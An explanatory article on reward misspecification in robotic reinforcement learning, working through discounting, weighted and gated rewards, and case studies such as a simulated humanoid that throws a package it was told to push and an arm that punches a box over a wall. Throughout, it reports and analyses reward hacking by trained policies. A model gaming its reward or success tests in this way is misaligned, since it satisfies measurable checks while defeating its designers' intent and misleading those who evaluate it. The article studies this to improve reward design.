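# Reward misspecification in robotic reinforcement learning: how one scalar reward yields policies that succeed and still violate the task's intent

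## How a simulated robot is trained, and three ways to judge what it does

Reward misspecification is a fault in the instructions a designer gives a reinforcement learning system. Such a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and the designer usually writes the formula for that reward. If the formula leaves out something the designer cared about, the system can collect plenty of reward through behaviour nobody wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter, although its owner wants everything back in its proper place. The robot might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. Misspecification causes this kind of behaviour, which researchers call "reward hacking" or "specification gaming".

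Robots are especially prone to reward misspecification because much of what people want from them is about how they move (gently, upright, with both hands), while the easiest thing to measure is where an object ended up.

### The training loop

Most of this training takes place in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move, collide and fall. At each short time step $t$, the simulator supplies the state $S_t$, a list of numbers such as joint angles, speeds and the positions of nearby objects. The policy, usually a neural network, turns the state into an action $A_t$, for instance a target for each joint. The simulator then computes the new state $S_{t+1}$, and the reward function produces one number, the reward $R_{t+1}$. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes this cycle as $S_t \to A_t \to (R_{t+1}, S_{t+1})$. An episode is a run of these cycles that ends when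 the robot reaches the goal, falls over or runs out of time. The learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the robot tries again.

An untrained policy moves more or less at random, so it needs many attempts to learn a task. Simulators make this practical by running many copies of the same scene at once. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms on tabletop tasks for 50 million steps across 2,048 simultaneous copies. One of those tasks, plugging a charger into a socket, allows at most 200 steps per episode, so 50 million steps amount to at least 250,000 attempts.

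The algorithm does not maximise the reward at any single step. It maximises the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

The choice of $\gamma$ determines how much a delayed reward counts. After a delay of 100 steps, a reward of 10 still counts for about 3.7 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but for only 0.06 if $\gamma$ is 0.95. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives the example of a row of cells with a reward of 1 at one end. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent ignores everything beyond its next step. With $\gamma = 1$, a detour to the reward earns the same return as the shortest path. A value of 0.9 favours the shortest path. The designer therefore influences how quickly the agent seeks the reward by setting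 $\gamma$, which Murphy treats as a design choice just like the reward function.

### Building a reward out of several terms

Designers usually want several things at once and have one number to put them in. The standard method is a weighted sum: measure each thing separately, multiply it by a fixed weight, and add. Here is an invented reward for a four-legged robot that should trot forward for a fixed length of time:

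$$r = 1.0\,v + 0.5\,u - 0.2\,e$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $u$ is how level the trunk stays and $e$ is motor effort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A careful gait with $v = 0.4$, $u = 1.0$ and $e = 0.3$ earns 0.84 per step. A lunging gait with $v = 0.9$, $u = 0.3$ and $e = 0.8$ earns 0.89. Both episodes last equally long, so the lunge also has the higher return and training will favour it. Now raise the weight on $u$ from 0.5 to 0.6. The careful gait earns 0.94, the lunge 0.92, and the order flips. The weights set a rate of exchange between speed and a level trunk, and the designer has to guess that rate before seeing the gaits it will produce. (Note too that the formula has no term for which legs move together, although that is what makes a trot a trot.)

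Rewards used in practice look much the same. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 write reward functions as computer code. One reward printed in the paper, for a robot hand turning an object to a target orientation, adds 0.5 times a rotation term and 0.3 times a term for fingertips near the object, then subtracts 0.2 times a penalty for angular velocity. The penalty is at full strength just above a threshold speed and then shrinks exponentially, so that less than 1 percent of it remains one unit past the threshold. As printed, it penalizes fast spinning less than slower spinning, contrary to what its name suggests.

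Mistakes like this are easy to make, and people usually find them by training a policy and checking its behavior. Ma and colleagues cite a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners in which 92 percent reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89 percent said the results were suboptimal.

A sparse reward is 1 when the robot reaches the goal and 0 at every other step, which gives the robot almost nothing to learn from. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains, all unsuccessful attempts have the same sum of rewards, so a near miss gets the same reward as flailing, and the algorithm has no guidance until the robot reaches the goal by chance. Even then, it must work out which of the preceding actions led to success. A dense reward also rewards partial progress, such as moving a hand nearer the charger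 or getting the charger off the table. On 12 tabletop tasks from the benchmark ManiSkill, Lee and colleagues measured an average success rate of 0.74 with the benchmark's hand-written dense rewards and 0.17 with sparse ones. On four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids, the success rate with sparse rewards was 0.00.

Dense rewards also carry a risk, because rewarding progress can change which policy is best. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it, let go and touch it again. A known remedy for this loop is to give the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any fixed score for states. The extra rewards then add up to a constant and cannot favour one policy over another. Suppose $\Phi$ is 1 at the ball and 0 away from it, with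 $\gamma = 0.95$. Touching the ball gives a reward of 0.95. Letting go gives a reward of $-1$, which counts as $-0.95$ after one step of discounting, so the loop adds up to zero. The fingertip term in the *Eureka* reward does not have this form, because it gives a reward at every step for being near.

### Return, success and intent

A designer can judge a trained policy in three ways, which can give different answers. The return measures how well the policy does according to the reward function. The success test checks whether the robot reached the goal, for example whether a box lies within 0.1 m of its target. The intent is everything the designer wanted from the task, written down or not, including how the robot should do it.

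A computer can calculate the return and the success test exactly, but it can't measure intent directly. Recent work instead uses an alignment score, which rates how closely a recorded behaviour follows the full instruction. Lee and colleagues recorded five videos of each policy and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that can assess images, rate each video four times on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged the ratings and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

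Such scores deserve some suspicion. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods of generating rewards for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot instructed to walk forward at a trot. A video model gave the policy from one older method an alignment score of 4.61 out of 5, almost level with the top score of 4.67. A separate measure, computed from the simulator's own data, gave the same policy 9.8 percent, while the best policy got 86.8 percent. That measure multiplies survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness together, so one bad factor can make the whole score low, and the gait itself may have been fine. Still, the policy did very badly on at least one of these factors, and the video model's score barely reflected it.

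Reward misspecification, then, is a gap between the reward function and the intent, such that a policy can earn a high return while violating the intent. Sadikoglu and colleagues describe how this might happen with the trot: the robot pulls itself along on its front legs and drags its hind legs, collecting a high reward for forward motion. They write the resulting distance from the intent as

$$\Delta_H(r;T) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[d_H(\tau, T)\right]$$

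Here $\tau$ is an episode produced by the policy trained on reward $r$, $T$ is the task, $d_H$ is how far the episode falls from what the user intended, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes. Nobody can evaluate $d_H$ directly, because it exists only as a human judgement. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead describes the gap as one between $r^*$, a reward function that represents the designer's real preferences, and $\hat{r}$, a proxy that the agent optimises. This is tidier, but it assumes that some reward function could capture the whole intent, which is open to dispute.

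The success test can miss violations of the task's intent because it usually checks only the end state, not how the robot reached it. A humanoid that throws a package onto the target instead of pushing it there still passes. The designer then sees a high return and a high success rate, and has little reason to watch the videos.

The problem is worse when the success rate also decides which reward function to keep. In each round of *Eureka*, the language model writes 16 candidate rewards, the system trains a policy on each, and the candidate whose policy scores best on the benchmark's own measure becomes the starting point for the next round. For 20 of the 29 tasks, that measure is a plain success test. On those tasks, if two policies succeed equally often, differences in how they behave don't affect which reward is kept, however many rounds the search runs.

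### Two failures that resemble misspecification

A robot that does the wrong thing may simply have failed to learn. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, has a miniature example in which one can check everything by hand. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and the opposite corner is worth 10. Each ordinary step costs 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. Two of the cells are pits that end the episode, normally at a cost of 10. The shortest way to the goal takes eight steps, so its return is seven discounted step costs plus the discounted prize:

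$$-0.60 + 0.95^7 \times 10 = 6.38$$

The nearest pit is four steps away. Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5. Going straight to a pit then returns $-0.29 + 0.95^3 \times 5 = 4.00$, which is still less than going to the goal returns, but the agent ended in a pit in all ten training runs. The pit is close and ends the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to discover the goal. Jueng then raised the pit reward to +20. The pit route now returns 16.86, more than the goal route, and the agent again chose the pit in all ten runs. The pit route returns more than the goal route when the pit reward is above 7.774.

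The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but only the +20 case is misspecification in Jueng's sense, where the undesired behaviour is the best one under the reward as written. Jueng admits to having first misread the +5 case as reward hacking. With the +5 pit, the fault is in the learning, so better exploration would help, whereas with the +20 pit a better learner would only find the undesired behaviour more reliably. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue more generally that the fault lies in the task specification, not the learning algorithm, and that a stronger algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

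Jueng could settle the question because a computer can find the exact best policy for 25 cells. Nobody can do that for a humanoid, but a weaker check is available. If a known behaviour that respects the intent earns a higher return than the trained policy, training has fallen short, whatever else may be wrong with the reward. Giving +5 for a pit was still a bad idea, even though the goal remained the better choice, because a reward can make the best policy hard to find even when that policy is the intended one.

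A policy that learned its task on a sound reward can still break down in new conditions, which is a separate failure from misspecification. If a robot that learned to walk on dry floors slips on a wet one, scoring the new episodes with the old reward function helps to tell the two apart. If the return drops sharply when the robot slips, the reward function still reflects the failure and the policy is at fault. If the return stays high while the robot does something nobody wanted, the reward was misspecified and the wet floor merely exposed it. *GIFT* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reward functions learned from human demonstrations. It counts a reward function as misspecified if it fits the demonstrations but misses the intent behind them because they covered only some situations, and it lists misgeneralisation outside the training conditions as a separate failure.

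### The reward design problem

Choosing a reward function is an optimisation problem, and its formal statement comes from work on animals. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the fitness an outsider uses to judge its life. They defined the optimal reward function as the one with which a learning agent achieves the highest expected fitness.

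Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a simulated animal that lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal gained a point of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Rewarding the animal only for not being hungry, the same condition that defined fitness, did very poorly. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. The size of the penalty had to be set carefully, because some rewards made quenched thirst so attractive that the animal did not eat often enough.

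Lee and colleagues adapt this to robots with instructions. Their reward design problem consists of an instruction $I$, an environment $E$ (what the robot can observe and do, and how the world responds), a space of possible reward functions $\mathcal{R}$, a learning algorithm $L$ that turns an environment and a reward function into a policy, and a score $S$ for how well the policy's behaviour matches the instruction. The task is to find

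$$R^\star \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} S\big(L(E,R),\, I\big)$$

The goal is to find the reward function whose trained policy scores best against the instruction. The reward appears in the formula only as an input to training, so the best $R$ may depend on the learning algorithm and need not look like a description of the task. Finding it also takes a lot of computation, because judging each candidate requires a full training run. *Eureka* used five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 candidates, for a total of 400.

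The ranking of rewards then depends on $S$. If $S$ is the success rate, a reward that teaches a humanoid to throw the package and one that teaches it to push the package are equally good solutions to the problem.

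## A humanoid told to push a package throws it

Lee and colleagues told a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package and push it to a target. With one of the rewards they tried, the robot got the package there 95 percent of the time, but by throwing it.

### The task and its success test

The package task is one of 27 in *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) for a simulated Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid robot, fitted with two dexterous hands. The objective is to move a box to a target position by any means. Lee and colleagues needed an instruction in words, so they wrote one telling the robot to walk to the package, stand behind it, "maintain contact, and push it to the goal location". A longer version adds that the robot should have both hands on the back of the box, keep its balance and move the box smoothly. The designers therefore put most of their intent into words,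 which is unusual.

The box is a cube with 0.8 m sides. Its simulated density is 5 kg per cubic metre, so it weighs only 2.56 kg, about as much as an empty cardboard box of that size. The target is roughly 1.5 to 2.5 m away, and the robot can easily throw the box that far.

At every step, the success test computes the horizontal distance between the box and the target. If it is below 0.1 m, the robot has succeeded and the episode ends. (The episode also ends if the robot's pelvis drops below 0.5 m, or after 500 steps.) The test doesn't include the box's height or speed, the position of the hands, or the robot's posture. A box flying over the target at chest height therefore passes as soon as it comes within 0.1 m horizontally. The robot may be toppling over at that moment, but the episode ends before the fall can reduce its reward.

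Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, found a similar weakness in another HumanoidBench task, pushing a box across a table. They used model predictive control, which needs no training and searches a short way ahead at every step for the best actions. With the benchmark's reward, the robot rushed the box to its target and ended up in postures from which it could not recover. That reward has terms for success, the box's distance from its target and the left hand's distance from the box, but none for balance. When Meser and colleagues ran the walking task's simulation past its usual end at two seconds, the median reward fell almost to zero.

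Their planner looked at most one second ahead, which may explain some of this behavior. But the same planner kept the robot balanced once they added terms for posture and stability. They also recommend longer episodes in which a new target appears after each success. A robot that had thrown itself off balance would then have trouble with the next target and lose reward.

### How Eureka and the Reward Design Agent revise a reward

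Eureka wrote the reward behind the throwing policy. After each round, its language model revises the best candidate using a record of each reward term's value at several points during training, a method Ma and colleagues call "reward reflection." If a term never rises, the policy may not be able to improve it, and if one term is far larger than the rest, it may be outweighing them. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only the overall task score instead, the average result on their nine Isaac tasks, which use standard simulated robots, fell by 28.6 percent.

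But these statistics cover only what the reward already measures. If no reward term tracks whether the robot's hands are on the box, they won't show that the robot has let go.

Lee and colleagues built the Reward Design Agent to fill this gap with a vision-language model, a language model that can also interpret images. It works in rounds:

1. The model, GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks. For the package there are seven, from standing upright to stopping the box within 0.1 m of the target.
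2. It writes eight candidate rewards, each a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks.
3. The system trains a policy on each candidate for 10 million steps and records three episodes.
4. GPT-5 looks at up to 20 still images from an episode, together with the values of the reward terms. It gives each subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains why.
5. The candidate with the highest average score goes forward. GPT-5 may reword one of the subtasks, and then it revises the reward code to fix the failures it found.

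After five rounds, the system keeps the best reward it has found. The process takes 240 to 360 hours of computation on an A100 graphics processor for one humanoid task.

Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same language model, instruction and training budget as the Reward Design Agent. Eureka's prompt therefore included the requirement that the robot maintain contact, so a missing requirement cannot explain the throw. Both systems prompt the model for a reward that "maximizes the likelihood of task success", but only the Reward Design Agent asks it to look for unintended behaviour in the recordings. The Reward Design Agent also uses the model's subtask scores to select rewards, so its score $S$ in the reward design problem differs from Eureka's.

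### What the policies did

The table gives the results for the package and the averages for both benchmarks. The last row of each group gives the results for the reward that the benchmark's designers wrote by hand.

| Tasks | Reward from | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Package | Eureka | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| | Reward Design Agent | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| | Benchmark designers | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Eureka | 0.52 | 0.47 |
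| | Reward Design Agent | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| | Benchmark designers | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| | Benchmark designers | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The two automatic methods have nearly equal success on the package task, but their alignment scores differ widely, at 0.29 and 0.67. GPT-4.1 rated the videos from 1 to 5, and these scores correspond to average ratings of about 2.2 and 3.7. Its instructions describe a 2 as mostly incorrect, with major steps missing, and a 4 as following most steps with minor mistakes, so even the better-aligned policy falls somewhat short of the task instruction.

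Across the four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent has higher alignment but a lower success rate than Eureka. Eureka succeeded more often at moving a box to its target on the table (0.80 against 0.67) and getting a basketball into the hoop (0.33 against 0.00), and neither method completed the door task. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument for the agent on alignment.

On the tabletop tasks the difference is small. Lee and colleagues suggest that the statistics are good enough for short tasks, which seems mostly right, though there are exceptions in both directions. With Eureka's reward, a robot arm told to stand a peg upright succeeded every time but scored only 0.46 on alignment. But watching the recordings does not always produce a better reward. When the task was to insert a peg into a hole from the side, Eureka scored 0.99 on success and 0.88 on alignment,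 while the Reward Design Agent scored 0.67 and 0.50.

Lee and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered by starting from Eureka and adding the parts one at a time. They averaged the results over the package task and the task of plugging in a charger. Eureka alone had an alignment of 0.31 and a success rate of 0.50. Continuing each round from the previous round's best policy, instead of training from scratch, raised these to 0.35 and 0.55. Adding the analysis of recordings raised them to 0.82 and 0.83, the largest gain in both. Splitting the instruction into subtasks raised them to 0.84 and 1.00.

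That last gain in success is doubtful. In the per-task charts, the full system's success rate is 1.00 on the package task but only 0.67 on the charger task, which averages to 0.83, no better than without subtasks. The number of candidates may explain the mismatch. The ablation's full system seems to have used eight candidates per round on both tasks, whereas the main tabletop experiments used four, and Lee and colleagues found that success rose from 0.20 with one candidate per round to 0.90 with four. The discrepancy is much too small to cancel the gain from analysing the recordings.

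### Why a throw can earn more than a push

Discounting alone can be enough to make training favour a throw. The illustration below uses two numbers from Lee and colleagues' humanoid experiments, the discount factor of 0.98 and a success bonus of 8 that appears in a package reward they published. The other numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out every reward term except the bonus.

Suppose a throw lands at step 60, and a careful push brings the box to the target at step 200 without fail. Seen from the start of the episode, the two bonuses are worth

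$$0.98^{60} \times 8 = 2.38 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.98^{200} \times 8 = 0.14$$

The throw is worth 17 times as much as the push. It could miss 94 percent of the time and still break even with a push that never fails, because $0.14 / 2.38$ is about 0.06. A larger bonus would not change this ratio, which is $0.98^{140}$ for any bonus. The discount factor gives speed this much weight, though the designer never decided that it should. Many designers choose the discount factor to keep learning stable.

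The natural response is to charge for rough handling. Let $c$ be a penalty for a hard impact. The throw incurs all of it when the box lands at step 60, whether or not it hits the target. The push incurs 5 percent of it when the hands first meet the box at step 50. Let the throw hit the target 80 percent of the time. The expected returns are then

$$\text{throw: } 0.98^{60}(0.8 \times 8 - c) = 1.90 - 0.298\,c$$

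$$\text{push: } 0.98^{200} \times 8 - 0.98^{50} \times 0.05\,c = 0.141 - 0.0182\,c$$

A robot that stands still gets 0.

| Penalty $c$ | Throw | Push | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.14 | throw |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.05 | throw |
| 7 | −0.18 | 0.01 | push |
| 9 | −0.77 | −0.02 | stand still |

Pushing scores highest only if $c$ is between about 6.3 and 7.7. Below that range, the robot throws the package. Above it, standing still scores highest because the penalty for even a push's light touch exceeds the value of the distant bonus. Within the range, pushing scores at most 0.026 more than standing still, which is a very weak signal for a learning algorithm.

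If the push takes 300 steps instead of 200, its bonus shrinks to 0.019, and no value of $c$ works. Standing still beats the push once $c$ exceeds about 1, but the throw beats standing still until $c$ reaches 6.4. With these numbers, no penalty works once the push takes more than 209 steps. A penalty that works for a nearby target could therefore fail for a more distant one.

Raising the discount factor helps more here than tuning the penalty. At 0.999, the 200-step push is worth 6.55 and the throw that lands 80 percent of the time is worth 6.03, so the push is better even without a penalty, and it remains better than standing still until $c$ reaches about 138. A throw that never missed would be worth 7.53, but a penalty of just over 1 would make it worth less than the push. However, the algorithm must learn to predict rewards hundreds of steps ahead, which is harder.

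A throw can therefore collect more reward than a push, but we can't tell whether this explains Eureka's throw, because Lee and colleagues do not print the reward Eureka wrote for the package. Real rewards also have terms that add reward at every step, and these can favor finishing later. In the reward with the bonus of 8, the other terms add up to as much as 1.10 per step, which a robot forgoes if it finishes early. This is one reason a robot may park a package just short of its goal, as a later section describes. A throw may also have been easier to discover than a push.

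### Requiring both hands

The Reward Design Agent also began with the wrong behaviour on the package task. In a recording from an early round, the robot crouches by step 25, gets behind the box, leans its upper body against it and shoves. The hand-contact term was 0.14 at step 35 and 0.32 at step 45, where 1 means both hands are firmly in place. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and concluded that the reward for moving the box forward had outweighed the reward for using the hands.

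GPT-5 then reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the rear face throughout the push, and made two changes to the reward. It raised the weight on hand contact relative to forward speed, and it multiplied the rewards for forward motion and for progress towards the target by a number between 0 and 1 that measures contact:

$$\text{gate} = \min(\text{left-hand contact},\ \text{right-hand contact})$$

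Multiplying one reward term by another in this way is called gating. Taking the minimum over the two hands closes the gate completely if either hand is nowhere near the box, whereas an average would leave it half open as long as the other hand was well placed.

A product can succeed where a sum fails, as another invented example shows. Let $h$ be hand contact and $f$ the forward speed of the box. A torso shove has $h = 0.1$ and $f = 1.0$, and a push with both hands has $h = 0.6$ and $f = 0.4$. If the reward is the sum $h + f$, the shove earns 1.1 per step and the push earns 1.0. If the reward is $h + hf$, the shove earns 0.20 and the push 0.84.

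The designer could also have fixed the sum by giving contact a weight above 1.2. But in a sum, poor contact lowers the reward by a fixed amount, and enough speed can always make up for it. If the robot discovers a shove with $f = 1.5$, the weight has to rise above 2.2. The gated reward scales the reward for speed by the quality of contact, so the shove would need a speed of 7.4 to match the push's reward, more than 18 times the push's speed. With no contact, speed earns nothing. A gate therefore also suits the problem of the throw, because the rewards for the box's motion stop once it leaves the hands.

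Gating the success bonus would also fix the problem in the earlier calculation. If the 8 were multiplied by hand contact at the moment of arrival, the throw would earn nothing, so there would be no $c$ to tune and even the 300-step push would earn more than standing still. The robot might still kick the box most of the way and touch it only at the end, which is a reason to gate the step-by-step rewards too. GPT-5's notes on its revision mention a gate on forward motion and progress but none on the bonus, so a throw could still have earned the 8.

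A gate also needs an accurate measurement, and the revised code's contact term actually measures closeness. It computes the distance from each hand to the centre of the box's rear face, and the score falls exponentially with that distance, so it is highest when both hands are at the centre. Suppose the robot pushes naturally, with its palms flat on the box and 0.2 m to either side of the centre. Each hand then scores about 0.36, and the robot gets only about a third of the reward for moving the box.

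Another problem with gating appears early in training, before the robot has learned to satisfy the gate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) describes a walking reward, written by the language model Claude, that multiplies forward speed by scores for how upright the robot is and how well it faces forward. If an untrained robot scores 0.5 on each, its first steps receive a quarter of the speed reward they would receive without the gates, while large penalties for falling apply in full. A more successful humanoid reward in the same study added forward speed as a separate term. The study suggests that the gated reward failed because it weakened the signal the robot needed to discover walking, but it did not test this interpretation in a separate experiment. The Reward Design Agent may have avoided some of this problem because it can continue training from the previous round's best policy, and a robot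 that can already move a box has less to discover when a gate is added.

On the package task, alignment rose from 0.30 in the first round to almost 0.7 by the end, while the success rate was 1.00 from the first or second round onwards (the text and the caption differ on which). How much the gate contributed is unclear, because GPT-5 changed the weights in the same revision, several more revisions followed, and Lee and colleagues did not test the gate alone. The printed "before" code also doesn't match the recording. Its term for hand contact cannot exceed 0.15, but the log of the recording shows values up to 0.53, so the robot in the recording must have trained on different code. The printed code already had a gate on forward speed, based on the average of the two hands, but left progress towards the target ungated. The episode is good evidence that a vision-language model can spot a torso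 shove and propose a sensible repair, but weaker evidence about which code change fixed the behaviour.

### The human-written reward

Lee and colleagues present the package task as a case in which people also failed to write a good reward. Their paper contains three different accounts of what happened. In the introduction, the humanoid reaches the box but fails to deliver it. According to the opening figure's caption, it succeeds under the human-written reward by kicking or throwing the box. In the per-task chart, that reward's success rate is 0.00. The human-written rewards' averages across the four humanoid tasks also differ, with 0.25 alignment and 0.08 success in the text but 0.16 and 0.05 in the chart. The chart's averages follow from its per-task figures, so the charts are more reliable.

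Older results also fit the charts. Sferrazza and colleagues trained three algorithms on this reward and got average returns between −3,656 and −18,015, where 1,500 would count as solving the task. If those episodes ran for their full 1,000 steps, the worst average is about −18 per step, which would put the box about 6 m from its target, probably because the robot had knocked it away.

It is also doubtful whether this was a fair test of human reward design. The formula is

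$$r = -3\,d_{\text{goal}} - 0.1\,d_{\text{hands}} + \text{stable} + \min(1, z) + 1000 \times \text{success}$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance from the box to the target, $d_{\text{hands}}$ is the distance from the box to the two hands added together, "stable" rewards a balanced posture, and $z$ is the height of the box. The term in $z$ pays the robot for raising the box up to a metre, and Sferrazza and colleagues report that their own policy struggled to lift it. They apparently had lifting and carrying in mind. Lee and colleagues then judged the result against an instruction to push, which the designers of the reward had never seen.

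A rule change may have made matters worse: falling over did not end the episode in the original task, but it does in the version Lee and colleagues print. At the start, with the box 2 m from the target and both hands about 2 m from the box, the formula gives roughly −5 per step even to a robot with perfect balance. Standing there for all 500 steps returns about −250 after discounting, while falling over at step 30 returns about −114. If the new rule also applied when they trained on the human-written reward, the robot could get a higher return by falling over quickly than by standing still. That would also be a misspecification, caused by combining one person's reward with another's termination rule.

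### How far to trust the alignment scores

The simulator computed the success rate of 0.95, and anyone watching can see the robot throw the package, so the central finding does not depend on the alignment scores. How much better the Reward Design Agent did is less certain.

Lee and colleagues used three random seeds per task, so each alignment score describes three policies. They report that each score averages 60 ratings by GPT-4.1. An average of 60 five-point ratings can take 241 values, but all 64 scores in the per-task charts match multiples of 1/24 rounded to two decimals. Six ratings per task would produce that pattern, so the charts may be based on fewer ratings than reported. Lee and colleagues also say they rescaled the ratings by dividing by 5, which cannot produce a score below 0.2, but many scores in the charts are lower.

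At least one of the judge's alignment scores is also seriously wrong, or measures something other than the task. On the basketball task, the Reward Design Agent's policies have a perfect alignment score of 1.00 but a success rate of 0.00. The judge's instructions require the robot to achieve all its goals for a top rating, and Lee and colleagues write that rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Without basketball, the average alignment score on the humanoid tasks is 0.60 for the Reward Design Agent and 0.46 for Eureka, so the lead shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

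Such models often make errors of this kind. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, on recordings of real robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a failed attempt to pull out a drawer and 2 out of 5 to a successful one. Lee and colleagues' judge is also limited to 50 images per video. In a 500-step episode that is one image every ten steps, too few to tell a gentle contact from a hard one. The judge rated the torso shove (0.30) and the throw (0.29) almost the same, although most people would prefer the shove.

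The grading may also favor the Reward Design Agent. GPT-5 reviews recordings to decide which of the agent's rewards to keep, and a model from the same company then grades the final policies. Eureka's rewards were not selected this way. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 as the judge to reduce this bias, but the two models may well share blind spots. The project page for *RDA* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the paper and calls their system the only one to solve package delivery. That is true only if solving the task includes following the instruction, because Eureka passed the success test 95 percent of the time.

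Human ratings would be the obvious check, and other studies of humanoids have collected them. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compared two methods that earned similar returns on most tasks, yet a large majority of participants found one method's movements more natural. Ma and colleagues also used human feedback. A person watched Eureka's running humanoid and described what to change, and the language model rewrote the reward to match. The new policy ran at a speed of 5.58, down from 7.53, but 15 of the 20 people who saw videos of both policies preferred it. Eureka's usual selection would have kept the faster policy because the task's own measure rewarded speed.

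## An arm that punches and throws a box over a wall

The humanoid's throw was a violation because Lee and colleagues had asked for a push. Seven years earlier, Vargas, Bhoite and Barati Farimani (2019) trained a simulated robot arm that learned to launch a box across a table, and they published the result as an achievement. Their paper, *Creativity in Robot Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defines creativity as the ability to autonomously find novel ways around obstacles to reach a given goal, and counts what the arm did as an example.

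### The task and its reward

The arm is a simulated Fetch, a research robot with a two-fingered gripper. It has to get a 2 kg box to a target elsewhere on the table. One version of the task puts a 3 cm high wall in the way, and another puts a 2 cm deep ditch there. The target lies 25 to 55 cm from where the gripper starts. Vargas and colleagues describe it as always out of reach, so the arm can't carry the box there, and if it slides the box, the wall or the ditch stops it. A third version keeps the wall but draws targets from 10 to 70 cm away, so the arm can reach some of them.

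The reward at each step depends only on the position of the box $b_t$ and the target $g$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \lVert b_t - g \rVert < 0.05 \text{ m} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An episode lasts 60 steps, or 2.76 seconds of simulated time, so the worst return is −60. The best return in practice is about −10, because the gripper needs about six steps to reach the box and another four or five to launch it. The box must stay at the target to keep earning 0, so this test is stricter than the one for the humanoid's package, which can pass in mid-air.

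Vargas and colleagues deliberately chose a sparse reward. They argue that rewarding partial progress would lead the robot to the designers' own solution and hinder exploration. To make up for the missing guidance, they used hindsight experience replay, which reuses failed attempts by treating the place where the box ended up as the target. If the box clears the wall by accident and lands in the wrong place, the robot can still learn from that attempt how to reach that place.

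### Punching came first

The robot first learned to punch the box, although Vargas and colleagues had expected it to learn to throw. It pressed the slightly elastic box hard against the table and let go, and the box sprang over the obstacle. Punching was quicker to learn because it takes less skill with the gripper. With more training the robot also learned to grip the box and throw it, which often but not always brought a higher reward. In the wall version, the wall blocks a punched box from reaching a nearby target, so the robot punched more often when the target was far away.

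The policy receives 25 numbers describing the gripper and the box (positions, rotations and speeds), plus the target's coordinates. These inputs don't include the box's weight, friction or elasticity. The robot learned by trial and error where to press and how hard.

It's not clear how much of this would work with a real box. Vargas and colleagues write that the robot "discovered" that the box was flexible, and they don't mention making it flexible. Their simulator, MuJoCo, treats contacts between bodies as slightly soft, so some of the bounce may come from the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walking robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They blame such cases on false assumptions about the simulator's physics, which the designer may not have been aware of making. If someone had wanted a skill to use on real boxes, a punch that relied on the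 simulator's physics might have been a failure for that reason alone.

### Why a cost per step favours a gamble

Leaving out discounting, a robot that gets the box to the target after $T$ steps has a return of $-T$, and a robot that fails has −60. If an approach works with probability $p$, its expected return is

$$-pT - 60(1-p) = -60 + p\,(60 - T)$$

An immediate throw might land the box at step 10, while a slower approach that first moves the box to a better spot might land it at step 30. (Step 10 is about the robot's best time, and step 30 is invented.) Their expected returns are $-60 + 50p$ and $-60 + 30q$, where $p$ and $q$ are their respective chances of success. The immediate throw has the higher expected return whenever $p$ is more than 0.6 times $q$. For example, an immediate throw that works 70 percent of the time has a higher expected return than a slower approach that always works.

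Much of this comes from the 60-step limit, because a missed throw incurs a penalty of 1 per step only until the episode ends. If episodes lasted 600 steps, the total penalty for a miss would be larger, and the hasty throw would have to be at least 97 percent as reliable as the careful one to earn as much reward.

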